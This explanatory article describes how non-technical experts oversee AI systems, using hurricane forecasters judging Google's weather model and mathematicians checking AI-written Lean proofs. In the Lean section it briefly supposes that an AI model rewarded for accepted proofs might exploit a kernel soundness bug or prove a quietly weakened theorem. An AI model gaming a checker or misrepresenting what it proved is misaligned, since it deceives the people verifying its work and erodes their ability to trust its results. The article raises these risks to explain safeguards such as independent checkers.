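# How scientists and ethicists can oversee AI models in science and public policy without deep technical knowledge

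## What experts without machine-learning training can check

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people who have some authority over what it does. Hospitals, weather services, laboratories and welfare offices now use such systems. The people they ask to supervise them have often trained in medicine, meteorology or social work rather than machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. For example, a hospital might ask a radiologist who has read scans for twenty years to approve a tool for reading head scans. The tool marks suspect regions on each scan and gives a probability that the patient has a bleed in the brain. Inside, it is a long list of numbers that software adjusted during training, and she could not learn whether the tool is safe by reading them.

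The radiologist is a domain expert, meaning someone trained in the subject a model is about. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 publications on building machine-learning systems and found that researchers often left "expert" undefined, rarely looked beyond degrees and professional certificates, and mostly wanted textbook knowledge from their experts, for instance to label training data. A radiologist who labels scans for training helps to build a tool but does not oversee it. An ethicist is trained to analyse whether an action or policy is right, fair or justified, and in this hospital might ask whether shorter waits for most patients can justify more missed bleeds among the oldest. Either of them becomes an overseer once the hospital makes them responsible for checking the tool and acting on what they find.

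A human is in the loop if the hospital's rules require a radiologist to see each result, and allow her to change it, before it reaches the emergency doctor. She is then doing case review, which means checking outputs one at a time. System review covers the whole model, including its purpose and its record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the source of this section's brain-scan example, makes much the same distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. It gives the examples of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, and a designer who watches performance over many patients and eventually retrains the model. Some faults can be found only through system review. A radiologist checking one scan at a time would struggle to distinguish a tool that misses 5% of bleeds in men and 15% in women from one that misses 10% in everybody.

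Verification means checking that a model was built as specified, for example that the tool returns a probability for every scan format on the hospital's list. (Hurricane forecasters use "verification" to mean comparing forecasts with what happened.) Validation means checking that a model is right for the question it is used to answer, for example that the tool finds bleeds in this hospital's patients. A tool can pass verification and still fail validation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should lead one to reject it. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) describes work by Skitka and colleagues (1999) in which experienced pilots followed automated advice although other information contradicted it.

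### Questions that need no code

The radiologist's answer should depend in large part on facts outside the software. She can ask whether the tool addresses the right question. A probability of a bleed helps in deciding whose scan to read first, but helps much less in deciding who needs surgery. She can also ask whether the data mean what the developers think they mean. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher of science Emanuele Ratti (2026) describes how a network might sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information left in the image by mistake. Ratti concedes that such shortcuts are hard to anticipate, but someone who knows how technicians make and store the scans at least knows where to look. She can also compare the tool's outputs with what later scans and operations revealed.

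Who bears the errors is also a question for her, even though the answer ends up inside a formula. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed. Tool A flags 60 patients, 40 of them correctly, so it misses 10 bleeds and raises 20 false alarms. Tool B flags 100, 48 of them correctly, so it misses 2 and raises 52 false alarms. Engineers describe such results by precision (the share of flags that are right: 0.67 for A, 0.48 for B) and recall (the share of real bleeds flagged: 0.80 for A, 0.96 for B). They often combine the two into one score:

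F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Tool A scores higher with β = 1 (0.73 to 0.64), but tool B does with β = 2 (0.80 to 0.77). The code and data don't determine which β to use. As Ratti points out, the choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A radiologist can judge that from knowing how a missed bleed affects a patient and how fifty false alarms affect a night shift.

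Accuracy alone does not settle whether the hospital should use the tool. Management may plan to employ fewer radiologists at night, or patients may have no way to learn that a machine put them at the back of the queue. An ethicist can assess these issues with little more technical information than the error counts above.

Other checks need technical staff. Data leakage occurs when information from the test cases gets into training, for instance because both sets include scans of the same patient, and it makes the test score misleadingly high. Finding it requires examining how the developers divided their data. Other problems include software faults, which might swap left and right on scans from one manufacturer's machine, and drift, a decline in performance over time as patients or equipment change. The radiologist may well be the first to notice an unusual run of misses, but technical staff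 have to trace the cause.

What experts can check without programming depends on how a model is built. Ratti notes that psychiatrists have typically helped choose the measurements that go into a model, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, and they can judge whether those measurements make sense. Software increasingly constructs the measurements too, and when it does, psychiatrists lose this check.

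### What an overseer needs

Effective oversight takes more than knowing what to ask. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if they have the power to intervene (causal power), access to information (epistemic access), attention (self-control) and the right motive (fitting intentions).

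An overseer's power can be modest. For a tool that ranks university applicants, the ability to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier may be enough. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or an office in which nobody acts on the overseer's objections, does not count. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because a person carries the responsibility for harm without the means to prevent it. They may also weaken the other conditions. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, and they also felt less knowledgeable.

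Sterz and colleagues are fairly encouraging about access to information, the condition for oversight that seems to shut out people without machine-learning training. An overseer must understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to, but she needs to know only enough to reduce the risk. Some risks call for knowledge of social or cultural norms, which engineers may lack, and a physician who knows a disease well will more readily notice a wrong diagnosis. Seeing the system's output too early can also limit an overseer's access to information. For example, a judge who sees a high risk score before thinking about a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score. One remedy is to withhold the output until the person has reached a view.

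Overseers lose attention when the work is dull. Someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles cannot help drifting off when nothing happens for weeks. A reliable system makes this worse because it is then rational for the overseer to focus on other things. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats inattention as a job design problem and recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and real autonomy.

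The clearest example of a bad motive is a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns high rankings for applicants of colour. Role conflicts are surely more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must keep a hiring tool fair and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the manager can correct unfairness only by inviting people whom the tool scored lower. Accountability can also backfire. An overseer who has to file a report after every override (a decision that departs from the model's recommendation) may stop overriding.

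These conditions come from conceptual analysis, not measurement, and depend heavily on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say that they do not address how much effectiveness is enough. They also repeat an irony noted by earlier critics, that organisations often buy an AI system because they think it will outperform their experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. The European Union's AI Act nonetheless requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and experiments on how many errors such overseers catch give mixed results.

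### Can anyone have enough access?

One line of argument in philosophy implies that nobody, including engineers, can meet the access condition. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run too many steps, too fast, for any group of people to examine. Humans had always carried out and judged science, but he argued that these methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", so that people had to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

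Humphreys later extended the argument to neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI. In a traditional scientific model, most parts stand for something specific, such as temperature or pressure. Humphreys held that in a neural network, the computer constructs the internal representations, spreading each feature across many units that also help represent other features. These features may not match any concept that scientists have. If so, scientists cannot translate the model's workings into the terms of their own field or judge the model by that field's standards.

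In a reply published in January 2026, Ratti first defines control over a method by two conditions. "Tracking" means that the method is held to standards that a scientific community accepts. "Tracing" means that at least one scientist can follow how the method reached its result. A biologist who copies DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, a routine laboratory procedure, meets both conditions because each step has benchmarks and she can explain how the outcome came about. Control is a matter of degree and increases as the two conditions are better met.

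Ratti then argues that opacity harms control only for some goals. Many cancer biologists want to explain how a tumour arises, which means knowing which biological parts act on which. A large model can't help with that, because nobody can map its components onto genes and proteins. But biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular classes, and they can compare a model's classes with clinical and laboratory measures without needing to know how the model produced those classes. This seems right where such measures exist, but if a model's output concerns something that nobody has measured in another way, there is nothing to compare it with, and Humphreys's worry still applies.

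Ratti also argues that a machine-learning system is much more than its internal representations. People define the problem, collect and clean the data, decide what counts as success and choose when to deploy. These decisions involve trade-offs. For example, including records from a poorly served district may make a medical data set more representative but leave it full of gaps, and somebody has to decide which matters more. In Ratti's view, scientists keep control of goals, data and standards by making such decisions. The argument establishes that humans keep control, but not that domain experts do. Data scientists make many of these choices, and a biologist who first sees the model when it is finished has had no part in them.

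Ratti does not claim full control either. Large models are good at classification but poor at explanation, so biologists who adopt them tend to shift from explaining towards predicting and classifying. An overseer who checks only whether a model meets its stated goal would not notice that the goal had changed. The two philosophers may also disagree less than their dispute suggests. According to Crooked Timber (2026), Humphreys saw about thirty years ago that a network can be useful for gaining knowledge even if people cannot understand how it works.

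### Scientists and explanation tools

If domain experts keep control by taking part in design, it matters whether they and the developers can talk to each other. Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024), in *It is there, and you need it*, studied this at a large natural-science research centre where scientists had more data than they could process by hand but made little use of the AI software that colleagues in the same building had written for them. The study is based on ten interviews, five with people from the development side and five with scientists who were all doctoral students.

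Every scientist observed in the study struggled with a basic step, using the command line, the text window where users had to type instructions to start the software. One could not find out from the printed guide how to open the program. Developers assumed that users had the basic skills and would ask if they were stuck, but the scientists were embarrassed to ask. Projects that required the two groups to meet every week went better, although one scientist recalled that it took around three months before they could understand each other. The study was small and covered only one institution. Its findings about installing software may be out of date, but both sides probably still make the same mistaken assumptions.

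Developers usually respond to opacity by adding explanations, such as displays that show which inputs weighed most in a result. Simkute, whose thesis draws on the same interviews, found that the scientists had never used such features or thought about them. The leader of the AI team liked a slider that showed only the parts of an output for which the model's confidence was, say, 90%. When asked how users would learn about the slider, the leader searched the training booklet and found no mention of it. Another developer tried to demonstrate the confidence display but could not get it to run.

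In the wider literature that Simkute reviewed, experts also often rejected explanation tools as too technical or as irrelevant to their task or field. Public administrators in education and employment could not use interactive charts designed to show patterns in their data. Physicians wanted to compare a patient with earlier cases, but the AI output gave them no access to those cases. Bhatt and colleagues (2020) interviewed people in 30 organisations and found that explanations mainly served software engineers looking for faults in a model. Explanations also do not reliably help the experts who accept them. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to follow a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

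According to *Comparables XAI* (2026), the common techniques for explaining AI results still demand numeracy and practice in reading graphs because researchers developed them mainly for engineers and data scientists. The paper proposes explaining a result through similar examples instead. But even technical training does not fully protect against misplaced trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people with and without a background in AI both trusted numerical explanations too much.

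The interviewed scientists instead checked outputs by eye. One told Simkute about checking a few, trusting the rest if those seemed fine, and checking more if several were wrong. This requires knowing what a good result looks like, but no knowledge of the model. However, a small sample can easily miss uncommon errors. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of ten will contain no error about 82% of the time. The scientist would have to check about 150 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

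## Hurricane forecasters and Google's weather model

The scientists Simkute interviewed checked a few outputs by eye and trusted the rest. Staff at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami are much more thorough. After each season they compare their forecasts, and those of the main models they used, with what the storms did. They can therefore judge an AI model without knowing how it works inside, which is useful because they did not build it. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry as saying that most designers of these models are software engineers rather than meteorologists.

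### From many models to one forecast

While a storm is active, the NHC issues an official forecast every six hours. It gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Forecasters have three hours to prepare it, which is too short for some important models to finish. If the cycle starts at noon Universal Time, the forecast goes out at 3 pm, but the noon run of the Global Forecast System, a US global model, finishes at about 4 pm. Forecasters instead use the 6 am run, shifted so that its predicted position and strength for noon match the storm's actual position and strength.

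Hurricane forecasters can choose from several kinds of model. Dynamical models solve the physical equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Statistical models are based on how earlier storms behaved. Consensus models combine the results of other models, in the simplest case by averaging them. One of the best, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights its component models by their past performance and is designed to correct their biases.

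AI weather models start from current conditions, as dynamical models do, but apply relationships learned from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations. Once trained, they run much faster. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) describes how the NHC adopted them. Staff and outside partners tested the models before using any for operational decisions, and forecasters began to use them as guidance during the 2025 season as they gained experience. One of these models came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Under a research agreement with NOAA, the US agency that includes the NHC, Google supplies forecasts in near real time and the NHC evaluates them.

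Google's model affects the official forecast only through a human forecaster, who can follow it, give it some weight or ignore it. Forecasters cannot change the model themselves, but NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that the team regularly gives Google feedback.

### How the NHC scores a forecast

Forecasters call the scoring "verification", and *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After a storm, the NHC reconstructs the storm's "best track", a smoothed record of its position and wind speed at six-hour intervals. A forecast's track error is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the predicted position and the best-track position, measured in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

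An average error of 50 nautical miles might be excellent for erratic storms and poor for storms that move in a straight line. The NHC therefore also needs a baseline, a simple method whose errors show how much a more complex one adds. For track it uses CLIPER5, which predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, and has no information about the surrounding atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

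skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error at 48 hours was 190.6 nautical miles for the CLIPER5 baseline and 53.4 for the official forecast. The official forecast's skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%. A forecast that only matches the baseline has a skill of zero, and a worse one has negative skill.

The 2025 forecasts of storm strength, or intensity, show why the baseline matters. Five days ahead, the official forecast was wrong by 20.4 knots on average, 50% more than in the previous five years. But that year's storms were much harder to predict, and the error of the intensity baseline, a similar simple model called Decay-SHIFOR5, rose from 19.9 to 37.8 knots. Because the baseline's error grew proportionally more than the official forecast's, skill rose from 32% to 46%.

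Critics have argued that these baselines measure difficulty badly and that the NHC should use a consensus model instead. Cangialosi and colleagues reply with an unpublished NHC study of the years 1990–2009, in which CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track error at 24 hours but only 23% at 120 hours. They accept that the baselines are imperfect and probably less useful for judging a single storm.

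The NHC also compares models only on an identical set of forecasts. This mattered in 2025 because Google's model was not yet available for the first two Atlantic storms. At 48 hours, the official forecast error averaged 53.4 nautical miles across all 148 forecasts, but 49.2 across the 135 for which all the selected models could be compared. The other 13 must have had an average error of nearly 100. Google's error on the 135 shared forecasts was 41.4. Comparing that with 53.4 would give Google a 22% advantage, but its advantage on the same forecasts was 16%.

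### The 2025 results

The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The mean official track error grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, and was below the average of the previous five years at every interval. The table gives errors from Cangialosi and colleagues for the forecasts that all the compared models made. Google's figures are for its ensemble mean, the average of many runs of the model.

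| Hours ahead | Atlantic: CLIPER5 | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: Google | Eastern Pacific: CLIPER5 | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 41.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 32.4 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 71.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 149.0 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 230.9 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 323.2 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
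| 120 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 403.7 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

*Mean track error in nautical miles, 2025.*

From 24 to 72 hours, the errors of Google's model in the Atlantic were 15–18% smaller than the NHC's. Cangialosi and colleagues understate this difference when they write that the model "slightly outperformed" the NHC from 12 to 72 hours. The gap looks slight when expressed as skill, because at 72 hours the NHC's official forecast had a skill of 72% and Google's model 77%. At that range, Google's predicted position was on average 15 nautical miles closer to the storm than the NHC's.

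The differences at the shortest and longest forecast times in the Atlantic table are weaker evidence. Google's lead at 12 hours was under one nautical mile, while the smoothing in the best track alone can move a storm's recorded position by five to ten miles. The official forecast did a little better at 120 hours, but that average covers only 59 forecasts. Many were made six hours apart for the same few storms, so they amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests.

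In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts set accuracy records at lead times from 24 to 120 hours. Google's model was still more accurate at the longer lead times, with errors 27% smaller at 96 hours.

The forecasters were competitive with Google's model at predicting intensity. In the Atlantic, they were clearly better at 12 hours, with an error of 6.1 knots to Google's 7.1. Google's model was slightly better from 36 to 60 hours, and the two tied at 72. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters had the smaller error at every lead time.

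Rapid intensification, a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, is one of the hardest things to predict and among the most dangerous to miss. The NHC scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose ten episodes occur and a forecaster makes eight predictions, six of them correct. That makes six hits, four misses and two false alarms, so the index is 6/12, or 0.5. The formula leaves out correct forecasts that no episode would occur, which would otherwise dominate the score because rapid intensification is uncommon. It also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which people on a threatened coast might dispute.

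For storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–25, the official forecast had a higher index than the models in both basins and detected more of the episodes. This comparison provides little evidence about Google's model, because the NHC had it only in 2025. It may also overstate the forecasters' skill, because it covers only storms that did intensify rapidly and so leaves out false alarms about storms that never did. One of the large official errors of 2025 was for Jerry, a storm that did not strengthen as predicted.

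The NHC therefore scores its own forecasters by the same method as the models they oversee, and publishes the results even when the models do better. It has been less frank in its public statements. In the Q&A, Hogsett said that the official forecast was the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". That fits the combined Atlantic track results for 2023–25, in which the best individual model with a three-year record had about 5% less skill than the official forecast, but not the 2025 track results for Google's model.

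### Isaias and the 2026 season

Google's lead grew in 2026. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the season up to 6 September. Google's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecast at five days. On intensity, Google's model and the official forecast were about equally accurate, and HCCA was the most accurate.

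These figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and the Pacific storms probably dominate them. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had ten named storms all year and only one hurricane, in October. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026). In 2025, Google's advantage in four- and five-day forecasts was large in the eastern Pacific and roughly nil in the Atlantic, so the 30% may not apply to storms that threaten Florida. The NHC published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026. If it follows the same schedule, full figures for 2026 will arrive in spring 2027.

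Forecasters had to choose between models for Isaias, the one Atlantic hurricane. As it crossed the Gulf in early October, physics-based models predicted a track towards Louisiana or Mississippi, and AI models predicted one farther east, towards Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. On 7 October the NHC moved its forecast track east but kept it west of the tracks from both Google's model and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026).

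The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued at 4 am on 8 October, records the reasoning of the forecaster on duty, Papin, who also co-wrote the 2025 verification report. Papin gave more weight to Google's model and HCCA because they had been the best track guidance of the year. Papin also had physical reasons to expect a turn to the northeast and then north, since high pressure was building westwards from beyond the Bahamas and a trough of low pressure lay along the northern Gulf coast. For intensity, Papin relied partly on aircraft measurements, which showed that Isaias was strengthening despite moderate wind shear (a change of wind with height that tends to weaken hurricanes). Papin therefore set the short-term forecast near the high end of the guidance.

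Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October. Papin's forecast had put landfall roughly 60 nautical miles to the west, an ordinary error for a forecast nearly two days ahead. The hurricane warning already in force included Destin. The forecast peak wind of 110 mph was a little below the 120 mph Isaias reached before weakening.

*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google's model predicted the landfall to within a few hours three days in advance. The American and European physics-based ensembles predicted it too far west and at least a day late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. These are preliminary results from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leading the adoption of AI models at the NHC. Brennan told Meszaros that Google's model predicted intensity less accurately than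 the official forecast did.

Isaias is a good example of how a model's measured record can help an overseer. A forecaster who followed the physics-based models would have put the landfall much too far west. Following a model because it has done well on the same task is different from automation bias, although a long run of success could make forecasters slower to notice when the evidence contradicts it. A single storm proves little about a model, as Hogsett had warned in the Q&A.

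### Good on track, useless on intensity

The AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts shows that a model's record on one quantity can mislead people about its accuracy on another. WPLG Local 10 reports that its track forecasts in 2025 were about as good as Google's and better than those of the Centre's conventional model. But its intensity forecasts had negative skill, meaning they were less accurate than simple averages of past storms.

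The Centre's conventional model had the same fault. In the Atlantic in 2025, its average intensity error at 48 hours was 24.3 knots, worse than the baseline's 22.9. Global models tend to blur the small core where a hurricane's strongest winds blow, and an AI model that learns from similarly blurred data will probably do the same. A meteorologist would know to check for this, but a manager who had seen only the track scores might well approve the model for forecasting both track and intensity.

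In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction to the AI model's output. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the intensity error by a factor of three. But it applies only to the single-run version of the model, and forecasters rely more on the ensemble, whose many runs give a range of possible outcomes. WPLG Local 10 therefore advised readers to remain wary of the ensemble's intensity forecasts for the rest of the season.

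### Storms unlike those in the record

Average forecast accuracy over one or two seasons mostly reflects storms that resemble earlier ones. Physical equations apply just as well to a hurricane stronger than any on record, even if a computer can solve them only approximately. An AI model relies on relationships learned from past weather, which may not hold for such a storm. Researchers can test this by training a version of the model without the strongest storms and checking whether it can forecast them. Seasonal verification does not test this, because the model has usually learned from comparable storms.

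Hurricane Melissa came closest to such a test in the NHC's verified record. It struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, tying the Atlantic record for strength at landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* describes a difficult track forecast, with weak steering winds and wide disagreement among models. Google's model had the most accurate track forecast, comparable to or slightly better than the official one. But the official intensity forecast had smaller errors than all the model guidance up to 96 hours ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, the forecasters predicted that it would reach Jamaica as a 125-knot hurricane.

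This is encouraging for Google's forecasts of a storm's track and suggests that forecasters should keep using their own judgement on intensity. But it is only one storm, and it equalled the record rather than broke it. Underestimating intensity, as the European AI model did, would also do the most harm in a storm like this one.

An AI model's forecasts may also be physically inconsistent. The equations in a dynamical model link wind, pressure and temperature, but an AI model has to learn those links from data. Meteorologists can check for inconsistencies without reading any code, for example by asking whether the predicted winds are plausible given the predicted pressure, or whether the storm weakens as it should when it moves over mountains. The NHC's annual verification scores only a storm's position, maximum wind, size and formation, so a model could do well on it even if its forecast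 for the surrounding atmosphere were physically incoherent. That would matter to anyone who used the wider forecast to estimate rainfall or storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm drives ashore.

Forecasters also can't learn from good scores why a model was right. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this "makes us a little uncomfortable". The case still supports Ratti's claim that scientists can hold an opaque method to their own standards when they have something to compare it with. But they can't tell in advance which storms are ones for which the model's record is no guide. The NHC partly protects itself by continuing to run physics-based models. These make different errors from AI models, so when the two groups' forecasts differ widely, forecasters at least know to look harder.

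### What forecasters still add

The NHC's average track errors in the Atlantic in 2025 would have been smaller for forecasts 24 to 72 hours ahead if it had published Google's track unchanged. Its forecasters could not have known this when the season began, since the model had no operational record. By 2026 they knew how well it had done, but their track errors were still larger than the model's.

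This is partly because the forecasters were also aiming for consistency. A model's track can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and officials cannot order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. WPLG Local 10 reports that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. In the Atlantic in 2023–25, its four- and five-day forecasts changed less between cycles than those of HCCA or the main American, European and British models.

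Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026, shows the trade-off between low average error and a usable sequence of forecasts. Google's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts shifted erratically while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin judged that the official forecast found the right track faster and was more consistent about timing. But when a sudden shift in the models turns out to be right, a forecaster who adjusts gradually will at first have conveyed only part of the change.

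Forecasters can also collect more evidence. In September 2025 Imelda formed close to Hurricane Humberto, and the models split into two groups over where Imelda would go. To feed more observations into the models, the NHC had a research aircraft fly around both storms on the same mission, which it had never done before. The official track errors for Imelda were still large.

Most people also need to know how dangerous the storm will be where they live, rather than where its centre is. Brennan describes working out the hazards from the forecast as a main part of the forecaster's job. For Isaias, this meant deciding which stretches of coast needed surge and wind warnings, and telling residents there to leave if local officials asked them to. Track error does not measure how well forecasters do this.

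None of this shows that the forecasters' changes to the track itself are worth making. Their 2026 errors may come from keeping forecasts consistent, or from still giving Google's model too little weight, in which case human review adds error. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The NHC could test this by having forecasters record the track they think most likely before they smooth it, then scoring both versions against the best track.

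## Physicists and mathematicians checking AI-made proofs

People can check a hurricane forecast against the storm within days, but they have no similar test for a mathematical proof. Experts have traditionally had to read it, and for very long proofs even that may not be enough. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes what happened with the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but after years of work the journal's referees were reportedly only 99% certain of it. Hales then started a project to write out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check step by step, which took until 2014. AI developers now often supply such a version along with their models' proofs, usually in a language called Lean.

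### What Lean settles

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. Its core, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from fixed rules of logic. If the kernel has no faults and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions and the standard axioms of mathematics. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, so nobody has to understand the model to trust the result.

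But the kernel cannot determine whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote two lines of Lean that define a statement called "FermatsLastTheorem". In ordinary notation it is:

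for all natural numbers a, b, c and n: if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still accepts the claim as a statement because it is well formed. Adding the condition that a, b and c are greater than zero fixes the error.

People would soon notice Buzzard's mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates this with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds whenever a and b are zero or greater. Suppose an AI agent writes a Lean version that requires both to be at least 1. The agent can prove this version and the kernel will accept the proof, but the theorem no longer covers a = ¼ and b = 4.

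Lean's conventions can also mislead people who know the mathematics well. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. For example, the square root of a negative number is 0 in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, is about where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians leave this function undefined at 1. Fukui describes how Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that an early Lean version of the hypothesis depended on the value Lean assigned there. If that value had been 0, the Lean version would have been false for a reason unrelated to the actual hypothesis. Two other mathematicians showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point.

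### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before trusting a claim because "the proof is checked in Lean", especially if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, rather than a different one?
4. Is the proof valid?

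A mathematician who reads Lean can usually answer the first question easily. Answering the second can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to make any claim about the proof until it had compiled. Even a leading expert relied on the company for the means to check its work, in this case temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

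The third question matters because code can mislead readers. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". Someone can even redefine the natural numbers so that a theorem only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. An author can also skip a step with the command "sorry" or add a false axiom, but Lean has a command that reveals both by listing every axiom a proof uses.

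The fourth question is whether the kernel itself can be trusted. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through, and an AI model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find and exploit another. The main safeguard is to check the proof with several independently written kernels.

Mathematicians soon had occasion to ask all four questions. On 20 November 2026, eight days after Buzzard's post, the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it met all four criteria:

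- Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof, working from an exported copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a few of the longest runs were still going on 22 November, so the communities expressed full confidence a little before the last checks finished. No check rejected the proof.

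Only the first of the four questions requires judging what the mathematics means. The others need computers and people who can run the software. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had answered the first question years earlier, when they wrote and vetted Mathlib's definition. Fukui calls them the proof's effective referees. They had no proof of their own to defend, and Fukui argues that a statement deserves more scrutiny if the proof's author chose it.

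### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI itself supplied the statement to be proved in its Yang–Mills proof. Yang and Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954, according to *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026). Physicists use such theories to describe forces, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. But nobody had shown that the quantum version is a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Showing this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half is proving the "mass gap", which means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

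In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the first half. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI had three sets of results to announce and gave each to a team of outside experts, whom it called shepherds. Their job was to understand and verify the proofs, explain them readably, check which earlier work the proofs used, and decide how to make the material public.

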